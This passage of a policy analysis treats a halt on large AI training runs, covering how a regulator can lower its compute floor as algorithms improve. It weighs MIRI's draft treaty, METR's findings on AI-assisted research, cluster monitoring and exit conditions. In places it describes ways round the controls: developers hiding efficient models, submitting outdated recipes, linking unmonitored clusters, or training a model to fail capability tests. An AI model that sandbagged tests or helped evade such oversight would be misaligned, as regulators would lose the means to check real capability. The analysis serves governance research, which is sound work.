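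The main advantage of raw compute is that outsiders can check it, and their estimates usually differ by much less than a factor of two. By contrast, an expert hired by C's developer might argue that A is 2, while the regulator's expert argues that it is 8. C would then have either 16% or 64% of T's effective compute, and would reach a floor of one half only on the regulator's estimate. The law could reduce such disputes by making the regulator's upper estimate binding unless the developer proves that A is lower.

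Publishing effective compute alongside raw compute could also expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition, as Heim and Koessler point out. A halt might reveal that progress even if the regulator published neither figure. If the regulator publicly stopped run C under an effective floor of one half, anyone who knew the size of the runs could calculate that C's methods were at least 6.25 times as efficient as T's. Rivals would learn that such an improvement was possible and which company to study. A leak of the recipes would be worse, since it could let developers below the floor catch up with T.

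The 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order prompted a similar debate, and one proposal was to adjust the threshold for efficiency. A developer using baseline methods would report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and one with better methods would report a smaller run if it expected the same capability. The regulator would have to estimate how much compute each level of capability requires and revise the baseline as better methods became standard.

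Critics of the proposal preferred the simple rule because complicated rules are harder to enforce and a reporting requirement only needs to cover the most powerful models of the day. A halt can't cover only those models, because it has to stop any model as capable as T, however little compute it uses. But ease of enforcement matters even more under a halt, because developers have much more to gain from disputing the numbers.

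### One factor for the whole industry

As a compromise, the regulator could estimate a single efficiency factor and apply it to every developer except T's developer. The others would not have to disclose their methods, and inspectors would only have to check raw compute. But such a factor assumes that all developers have equally good methods, which Ho calls clearly false in his Epoch AI article.

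An industry-wide factor has the same effect as a lower raw floor. If f is one half and the factor is 4, every run of 6.25×10^25 FLOP or more has to stop. The advantage of using a factor instead of choosing that number directly is that the regulator has to explain the number and can revise it when there is new evidence about efficiency.

The rule would wrongly stop developers with ordinary or outdated methods. If a developer with T's methods planned a run of 10^26 FLOP, the rule would count it as 4×10^26, or 80% of T's effective compute, when the true share was 20%. This error would mostly affect companies that had plenty of chips but had fallen behind in research, or that relied on published recipes.

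The rule would miss the most efficient developers, which are the most important to catch. If C's methods were 12.5 times as efficient as T's, C would match T's effective compute, but the rule would count it as having only 32% of that amount. Raising the factor to 26, the widest gap between major developers in the estimates discussed earlier, would lower the floor to just under 10^25 FLOP and stop C. But the higher factor would also stop a run of 10^25 FLOP that used T's methods and only 2% of T's compute.

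A regulator could limit the harm from a high factor by letting developers appeal. The industry-wide factor would apply by default, but a developer that thought its methods were less efficient could submit them for testing and receive its own factor. Only developers that stood to gain would have to reveal anything. The regulator would have to set the default high, because an efficient developer below the floor would have no reason to come forward. It would also have to verify that a developer used the recipe it submitted, for instance by checking the loss partway through the run. Otherwise the developer could submit an old recipe, receive a low factor and then train with a better recipe.

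## Whether efficiency keeps improving during a halt

The estimates of 3× to 60× a year come from a period when developers trained larger models every year and researchers published much of what they learned. A scale-wide halt would stop training runs from growing, but researchers could still run as many small experiments as their chips allowed. If efficiency kept improving for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might be able to train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* says that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible at that point.

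### The compute behind past improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, chose improvements that developers had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

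The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP to develop. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that the new version ran faster. This check can still take a lot of hardware. The experiments behind ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

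Barnett then counted how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He thinks this count overstates the effect of a limit, because researchers could have used their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer.

A scale-wide halt is far less restrictive than either limit. Barnett's FLOP limit covers all of a project's experiments together, while the halt's floor applies to each run separately. The transformer experiments used less than a millionth of the example floor of 5×10^25 FLOP. Even MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, which is twice as many chips as in Barnett's stricter case.

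However, the compute used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5× a year, leaving out improvements that took almost no FLOP. If that continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress. A floor of 10^24 FLOP would slow it only if researchers needed single experiments of that size, because otherwise they could spread the same total over many smaller runs.

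Barnett's totals are probably too low for the leading companies because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and anything companies kept secret. But the totals also reflect how much compute researchers used when it was plentiful, which may be more than they needed.

### Gains that depend on scale

A team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, studied whether improvements work in small models at all. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), they divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help only in large runs. They classified methods partly from the literature and partly by adding them to a reduced, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They estimated each method's efficiency factor from the model's loss.

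Three compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The compute-dependent methods did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. One was multi-query attention, which saves memory, and small models rarely run short of memory. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the study, co-author Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all past efficiency gains. He attributes nearly all of that to the transformer and its derivatives, which he credits with gains of 10× to 50× or more in large runs.

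FlashAttention, one of the three methods, performs the same calculation faster, so some of the 3.5× gain is probably a saving in chip time rather than FLOP. The team tested only one small model size and left out post-training and changes in data. The 99% figure is therefore little help in estimating how much developers could gain from better data during a halt.

A method can be discovered with little compute and still give its largest gains in big runs, so XLab's results don't necessarily conflict with Barnett's. The transformer is XLab's main example of a method that needs scale, yet its inventors tested it on eight chips. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it already had a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. Researchers could find a method like that during a halt and save it until large runs resumed. They would be more likely to miss a method that makes small models worse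 and large ones better, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this is much of an obstacle. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains.

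By both arguments, a halt with a high floor would probably have little effect on discovery. With a floor at one tenth of T's compute, developers could test new methods in runs almost a tenth of T's size. With a floor of 10^24 FLOP, their largest tests would be 1/500 of T's size, and they would learn less about which methods work at T's scale.

### What happens when experiments stop growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. They assume that

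dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the best methods and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when researchers have more compute, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

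The main forecast is for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, if compute grows only as fast as OpenAI projected, agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

The same equation can describe a halt. Suppose efficiency was improving 3.5× a year before the halt, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. For illustration, the table sets both exponents to 1, so doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of research and each doubling of efficiency halves it.

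| Experiment compute during the halt | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 3.5× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Stays constant | 2.3× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Doubles at once, then stays constant | 3.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |

A scale-wide halt alone would leave developers free to increase experiment compute. It limits the size of runs but not the number of chips, and stopping the largest runs would free chips for other uses. If developers used these to double their experiments, the first year would bring as much progress as a year without a halt. If they also kept buying chips at the old rate, progress might not slow at all. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post, makes a similar point about proposals to pause only very large runs. Algorithmic research uses a lot of compute, but mostly in many small runs.

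Whitfill and colleagues tested only part of their model, finding that time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they expected within two families of language models. This does not show that experiment compute determines how fast methods improve, which is the assumption that matters most for a halt. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input. In that version, progress continues under constant compute as long as research labour keeps growing. The main version rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

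### Losing the leader's models

Rivals have caught up with leading models partly by training on those models' outputs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models' outputs to train on and worse methods to steal.

A halt would only partly have this effect. Rivals trying to match T do not need a model better than T, though one would help. If T is on sale when the halt begins, they can train on its outputs unless the regulator bans this or cuts off access. If T's developer never released it, they could still use weaker models to generate and filter training data, but catching up should take longer.

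Known methods would also keep spreading as staff changed jobs and researchers shared what they knew. This would bring inefficient developers closer to the most efficient ones without any new discovery. More developers could then match T with the minimum compute needed, but that minimum would fall only if someone combined methods that different companies had kept secret.

### AI systems that do research

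Historical rates of efficiency improvement mostly reflect research by people. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of this research at some companies, and a halt on training would leave those systems running.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

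The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4× when it included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

METR measured overall progress, which combines better methods with more training compute. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of overall progress doubled without faster growth in compute, efficiency must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Methods that used to become 3× more efficient each year would then become 9× to 27× more efficient, because doubling the pace squares the annual gain and tripling it cubes the gain.

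Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. She suggests about 10×, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×.

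The same reasoning suggests that the acceleration would fade during a halt. To keep up a faster pace, a developer needs research labour that keeps growing faster than before. Better models have supplied that growth until now, but no developer could train a successor of T's size under a halt. Developers could run more copies of their existing models, but the copies would compete with experiments for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that AI-driven software progress could be self-reinforcing.

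Developers without strong internal models could get help from public ones. In a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly gaining abilities that matter for AI research, and that these gains are increasingly hard to measure. A regulator could restrict this help. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. In a halt, that rule would at first keep T out of its developer's research. In a longer halt, T would become available nine months after it finished training unless the regulator set a fixed cut-off date.

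### MIRI's limits on methods

MIRI's draft agreement tries to stop efficiency from improving at all. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, if efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has historically, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and any tolerable monitoring system would fail within a few years. Second, a single discovery could bring several years' progress with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by 7.2×, about two years' progress at the historical rate. Third, an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less compute from the start.

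The agreement covers research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on training across scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

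Inspectors could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research.

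The agreement would also limit training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to approved methods, such as those on a whitelist, and a new method in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research. A scale-wide halt could similarly require every run below the floor, or every run above some reporting limit, to use only methods that existed when the halt began.

A whitelist would do more to stop developers from using new methods than from discovering them. The transformer experiments took 4×10^19 FLOP, so MIRI's agreement would not monitor a similar project today. But to match T with a run below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer would need methods more than 50,000 times as efficient as T's. Inspectors would have a chance to notice the new method in any larger run. They would have to check datasets as well as code, since Ho suggested in an Epoch AI article that better data may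 account for most of the progress.

AI systems that do research are harder to control than human researchers. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, using existing models did not obviously threaten to bring superintelligence much closer, which made monitoring easier. METR's findings at Anthropic undermine that assumption. Inspectors might now have to tell whether a data centre running permitted models is answering customers' questions or designing a better training algorithm, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard that would be. A ban on research would also take time to legislate, so a regulator is more likely to have a whitelist ready for a sudden halt.

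### The AI Futures Project's compute cap

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, propose limiting the compute that companies can use for research. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify each job, and publish the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the figures. Capabilities research includes experiments, data generation, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of these, so the cap would limit AI labour as well as experiments.

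Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. With a 15% cap on capabilities research, it would have to move most of the difference to customers, safety research and other permitted uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. They think this is probably not enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any detail.

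The cap would cut the example company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. An efficiency gain of 10× a year would then fall to about 1.7× if the pace of research is proportional to compute, or to about 3× if the pace is proportional to the square root of compute.

The cap would restrict research less as the company bought more chips. If total compute tripled every year, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original total after about 16 months. In a longer halt, the regulator would need to limit the absolute amount of research compute or keep reducing the share.

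Companies would also try to label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes avoiding this problem by setting minimum shares for other uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by hiding valuable capabilities work there.

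If a halt limits research compute while the stock of chips grows, AI progress would be faster should the halt collapse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines an earlier AI Futures plan to pause software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimates, Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion would then happen 25 times faster than if it had begun when the pause did.

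### Low, middle and high rates

A regulator could plan with three rates, depending on what the halt restricts besides large runs.

| Yearly fall in required compute | What the halt restricts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Large runs, research compute, new methods and access to T | Enforcement mostly works, and AI systems add little |
| 10× | Large runs only | AI assistance roughly offsets the loss of large tests and better teachers |
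| 50× | Large runs only | AI assistance continues at the pace METR found at Anthropic, and extra chips go to experiments |

The low rate is close to the 1.9× a year that Forethought derived for a fixed, small amount of training compute. It also fits the table based on Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress falls to about 2× a year once experiment compute stops growing. If a halt restricted only the size of runs, a regulator would have no good reason to expect a rate this low.

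The middle rate of 10× a year equals Ho's best guess for the years before the halt. METR's 1.4× acceleration for the wider industry would raise it to about 25× a year. Losing large test runs and newer models to learn from should lower it again, but no one has measured by how much, so the return to 10× is a judgement.

The high rate uses a speed-up from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which calculates from METR's findings that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Applied to the old pace of 10× a year, that gives 10^1.7, or about 50× a year. The true rate could be higher. If efficiency alone was improving at twice its old pace, as in the lower end of Cotra's range, the rate would be 100× a year.

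If C's developer started with T's methods, a run of C's size could match T after almost four years at the low rate, or 13 months at the middle rate. The higher rates are most plausible early in a halt, while developers still have untested ideas and newly freed chips. They would be harder to sustain for several years unless research compute kept growing or developers found ways to build better AI researchers below the floor.

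## Lowering the floor over time

If methods keep improving during a halt, the regulator can compensate by lowering the floor as fast as the compute needed to match T falls:

F(t) = F0 / r^t

F0 is the floor on the day of the trigger, t is the number of years since then, and r is the catch-up rate. The table starts from the example floor of 5×10^25 FLOP, one tenth of T's compute.

| Catch-up rate (r) | Floor at the trigger (FLOP) | After one year | After two years |
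|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 5.6×10^24 |
| 10× a year | 5×10^25 | 5×10^24 | 5×10^23 |
| 60× a year | 5×10^25 | 8.3×10^23 | 1.4×10^22 |

The formula keeps the safety margin constant. Suppose a rival starts with T's methods and improves them tenfold in a year. Each FLOP is then ten times as effective, but the floor is ten times lower, so a run just under it still has only a tenth of T's effective compute.

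If the limit fell 10× a year, C could start on the day of the trigger but not five weeks later, and D could start any time in the first year. At 60× a year, C could start only in about the first three weeks and D only in the first seven months. At 3× a year, D could start any time in the first 25 months.

These dates apply to new runs. A run already under way mostly uses the methods it began with, so the regulator can reasonably judge it by the floor on its start date, as long as the developer does not switch to better methods partway through. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance and that developers report any they make.

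In practice the floor would fall in steps, and each step would have to be low enough to last until the next one. If the floor has to fall 10× a year, it would have to start at 5×10^24 FLOP with annual cuts but could start at 4.1×10^25 FLOP with monthly cuts.

### Errors in the rate compound

Nobody will know r when the halt is triggered. Ho's 80% interval for the years before a halt ran from 2× to 50× a year. At 2×, the example floor should be 2.5×10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.25×10^25 after two. At 50×, it should be 10^24 and then 2×10^22. The two floors differ 25-fold after one year and 625-fold after two.

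If the regulator lowers the floor tenfold each year but algorithms become 50 times more efficient each year, the floor will be 5 times too high after one year and 25 times after two. The tenfold margin in the first floor would cover this error for about 17 months if no rival started with better methods than T's. If the most efficient rival was already five times ahead, the remaining twofold margin would last only about five months.

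To stay safe for two years if algorithms improve 50× a year, the regulator could keep the 10× schedule but start 25 times lower, at 2×10^24 FLOP, or start at 5×10^25 and lower the floor 50× a year. Both floors reach 2×10^22 after two years, but the lower start stops D on the first day, while the steeper schedule does not affect D for seven months. The steeper schedule is better because it tightens restrictions only as the danger grows, and the regulator can slow it down if progress is slower than expected. The starting level should depend on how far ahead of T's methods a rival might already be.

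Frequent corrections would also help. A range of 2× to 50× a year implies a 25-fold uncertainty after a year, but only fivefold after six months and 2.2-fold after three. A regulator that could determine every three months how much compute it takes to match T would need a much smaller margin than one that checked once a year. This is difficult to determine because the regulator does not want anyone to match T.

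### Who lowers the floor

A regulator could lower the floor on a fixed schedule, after periodic reviews, or whenever testers find that a cheaper model matches T.

| Method | Who decides | When it acts | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The drafters, in advance | On preset dates | The assumed rate is wrong |
| Periodic review | A technical body, often with governments' approval | Months after the evidence appears, or longer | Governments delay or block the change |
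| Cut on discovery | Testers, under a rule that sets the size of the cut | After someone has trained the cheaper model | Developers hide the model, or it is already dangerous |

Under a fixed schedule, the floor keeps falling even if governments stop cooperating, and developers can see months ahead which runs they will have to give up. Some would use the notice to start as many runs as possible before each cut, so the steps should be small. The main weakness is that a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to events. If a newly published method cut the compute needed fivefold, a schedule that lowers the floor tenfold a year would take more than eight months to catch up.

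Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limits and giving regulators the power to act quickly on its advice. Their model is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that does not need a full vote in Parliament. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission has a duty to do this, since it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds as technology develops. The full wording, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, gives algorithmic improvements as one reason for a change but requires a change only "when necessary".

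A regulator with the power to act quickly may not use it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but that it had not committed to doing so. By then the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. If a regulator left a halt's floor unchanged for that long, it would be about 16 times too high if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, and more than 300 times too high if it grew 10× a year.

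The EU's threshold also shows that growing compute and improving methods can call for opposite changes. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would soon exceed 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to single out the most advanced models. Under a halt, the floor has to fall as matching T takes less compute, however many developers can afford larger runs. A panel that revised one number for both purposes could easily move it in the wrong direction.

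Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows much faster changes. The head of its technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, and then an Executive Council has to approve it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

The 30-day limit matters more than the speed. If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, the compute needed falls by only about a fifth in 30 days, so the floor would hardly be out of date when the council met. But if one of the two governments then refused to approve the cut, the floor would go back up, even though the better methods still existed. A halt could instead keep an emergency cut in force unless every council member voted to undo it. Governments would probably resist this, because it would let an international official restrict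 their largest companies indefinitely.

The reviewers also need evidence, which testers could supply by evaluating models trained just below the floor, much as Scher and colleagues propose for the runs their agreement would monitor. If newer models trained at that level were more capable, this would show that methods were improving before anyone used them to match T.

### Cutting the floor when a cheaper model appears

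Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous record. They do not trust capability tests to trigger a pause, but think a broad set of tests could show how far to move the compute limit. They leave open which tests to use, and call for a "substantial safety margin" until testing improves.

If the rule uses T's performance as its benchmark, it acts too late. The first model to prompt a cut would be as capable as T, and the halt is meant to prevent anyone from training such a model. The regulator would do better to use a weaker model as the benchmark. Suppose T's developer had earlier trained a small model, S, with 5×10^24 FLOP and the same methods as T. If a rival matched S six months into the halt with 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed for that performance would have fallen fivefold. The regulator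 could then cut the floor fivefold, from 5×10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, without anyone having come close to matching T.

This assumes that the rival's methods save as much compute at T's size as at S's. A scale-dependent improvement could save more in a larger run, which would make a fivefold cut too small. Better data filtering could save less, which would make the cut too large. A developer that had tuned its model to the tests could also prompt an unnecessary cut, so testers would need to check the model's abilities on problems the developer had not seen.

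The evidence also arrives late. If a training run takes four months, and testing and a decision take another two, the regulator is learning about methods that are six months old. By then, the compute needed will have fallen another 3.2-fold if efficiency improves 10× a year, or almost eightfold at 60× a year. The lowest compute anyone has used is also only an upper limit on what is necessary, because nobody may have tried a smaller run. The regulator should therefore cut the floor further than the record implies. In the example, a rate of 10× a year would justify a floor of about 3×10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25.

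Developers would have reasons to conceal an efficient model. If C's developer matched S with a fifth of the compute and told the regulator, the regulator would lower the floor for that developer's next run too. Mandatory testing of every model above a reporting limit would make efficient models harder to conceal, although a developer could still train its model to do badly on the tests.

The three methods work best together. A treaty could set a fairly steep schedule of reductions as the default, let a technical body adjust it every few months, and require an immediate cut when testers find a way to match a reference model with less compute. The floor would then keep falling even if the reviewers disagreed, and it could be lowered after a sudden discovery without waiting for the next review.

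### When small clusters can reach the floor

A lower floor is useful only if inspectors can enforce it. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. On the assumptions behind MIRI's 730-day figure, a cluster of 16 can perform about 5×10^23 operations a year. The table shows how long after the trigger a year-long run on a small cluster could reach the falling floor or match T. The last column assumes that the cluster's owner started with T's methods.

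| Catch-up rate | Ten linked clusters reach the floor | One cluster reaches the floor | One cluster can match T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60× a year | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These are the earliest dates at which the year-long run could begin, so the model would appear a year later. One cluster could also reach the floor before it could match T, because the floor is a tenth of the compute T's methods would need. But if a rival's methods were ten times as efficient as T's from the start, its cluster could match T as soon as it could reach the floor.

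The first column matters because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model together. Scher and colleagues try to stop developers from using it to avoid the limit by defining a cluster broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a task together. A developer who linked ten small clusters would be breaking the rules, but inspectors would have to detect the link before anyone could enforce them. The limit also covers memory, so nobody can collect slow chips with a lot of memory instead.

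*The Closing Window*, a later paper by Barnett, treats this as one of the main ways a compute limit could fail. It distinguishes two effects of more efficient algorithms. Large, monitored clusters can train dangerous models with less compute, which governments can address by lowering the limit. Small, unmonitored clusters can also begin to train such models, and lowering the limit won't prevent this unless inspectors can find those clusters.

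Barnett considers several responses to distributed training, most of which would also help against a single small cluster. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the number of chips they may contain, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden sites. He warns that competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers, and that tracking smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive.

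Lowering the limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Halving it delays the date when an unmonitored cluster can reach the floor by about seven and a half months if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, by less than four months at 10×, and by about two months at 60×. Once a 16-chip cluster can reach the floor, keeping up with a 3× rate would require lowering the limit to five chips after one year and one chip after two. Scher and colleagues already expect serious difficulty in finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

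At most rates of algorithmic progress, the falling floor can therefore extend a halt by a few years, but not indefinitely. In line with his earlier study of training improvements, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to restrict AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If research restrictions and other measures held progress to 2× a year, one unmonitored cluster would need more than six and a half years to reach the floor.

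*The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. Barnett also argues there is no clear point of no return. Governments do not know how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so they may learn only afterwards that they waited too long. He recommends that they prepare now by putting tamper-resistant location tracking on new chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, and encouraging small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips. These measures would reduce the number of places where someone could use improved methods unobserved, but they would not slow the improvement itself.

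### The cost of a lower floor

As the floor falls, the halt applies to smaller and more ordinary projects. At the 2024 prices used for the four example runs, a run at the initial floor costs about $35 million. After two years, a run at the floor would cost $3.9 million if the floor fell by a factor of 3 each year, $350,000 if it fell by a factor of 10, and about $10,000 if it fell by a factor of 60. Only large companies and well-funded laboratories can afford a $35 million run, but many university groups could afford a $10,000 one.

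At 10× a year, the example floor would drop to 10^24 FLOP after about 20 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that size by mid-2025. At 60× a year, the floor would drop to 1.4×10^22 FLOP after two years of a halt, which 16 H100s can reach in ten days. That is only slightly above the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

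The rules for monitored runs would also apply to smaller developers. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the developer of a monitored run must submit all its training code, give inspectors supervised access to all its training data, and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The data may include medical records or trade secrets, so the technical body must log who sees it and prevent copying.

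These are plausible demands on a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, but they would be very heavy for a hospital research group that wanted to train a model for a week. In the agreement, monitoring begins at one hundredth of the size at which prohibition begins. If a halt kept that ratio, monitoring would begin at 5×10^21 FLOP after two years at 10×, an amount 16 H100s can reach in less than four days.

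Exemptions would reduce the burden. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A falling floor makes exemptions more important, because more of the runs it stops will be unrelated to T's dangerous abilities. A lower floor also gives inspectors more applications to check, and a developer might describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

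If the floor kept falling, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it is certainly not morally desirable. A treaty could set a minimum for the floor that the regulator could not go below without a new agreement. This would protect ordinary users, but if methods kept improving, dangerous runs would eventually fall below that minimum. Governments would then have to rely on restricting research and controlling who can buy chips.

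### A floor that can also rise

The regulator may lower the floor too far. Suppose the schedule assumes that algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, but after a year the reviewers find that the true rate was 3×. The floor would be at 5×10^24 FLOP when 1.7×10^25 would have been low enough. Raising it would let D's developer begin a run that the schedule had needlessly blocked. The regulator might also raise the floor if it learned that T was a false alarm, or that developers had found reliable ways to control models like T.

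*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states could relax a limit on training compute. Finke imagines raising the limit gradually, with each increase depending on states meeting some condition. A large enough increase would effectively end the agreement. He looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out particular conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

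Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. He gives accuracy the most weight. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but he rates it low on accuracy because the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expected the limit to expire would also spend the final months preparing to scale up.

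He considers waiting for a period without AI-related incidents more accurate, but someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents from weaker models would also provide little evidence about stronger ones. The only condition he rates highly for accuracy is progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Experts disagree on how to measure this progress. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output, with the model passing only if they fail.

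Because of this disagreement, Finke recommends that the initial agreement leave out the conditions and run for five years while a new organisation works them out. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the states could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

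Finke's five-year term would be hard to combine with a steadily falling floor. If the example floor fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would be about 2×10^23 FLOP after five years. At 10× a year, it would be 5×10^20, which a single H100 could reach in six days. A halt of that length needs strong limits on research so that the floor can fall slowly. At 2× a year, it would still be at 1.6×10^24 FLOP when the term ended.

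Methods keep improving below the floor, so leaving it unchanged relaxes the halt. If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, skipping one monthly cut gives the largest permitted runs about 21% more effective compute. A regulator that wanted to loosen the rules cautiously could start by skipping cuts, test the resulting models, and raise the floor only if they proved safe.

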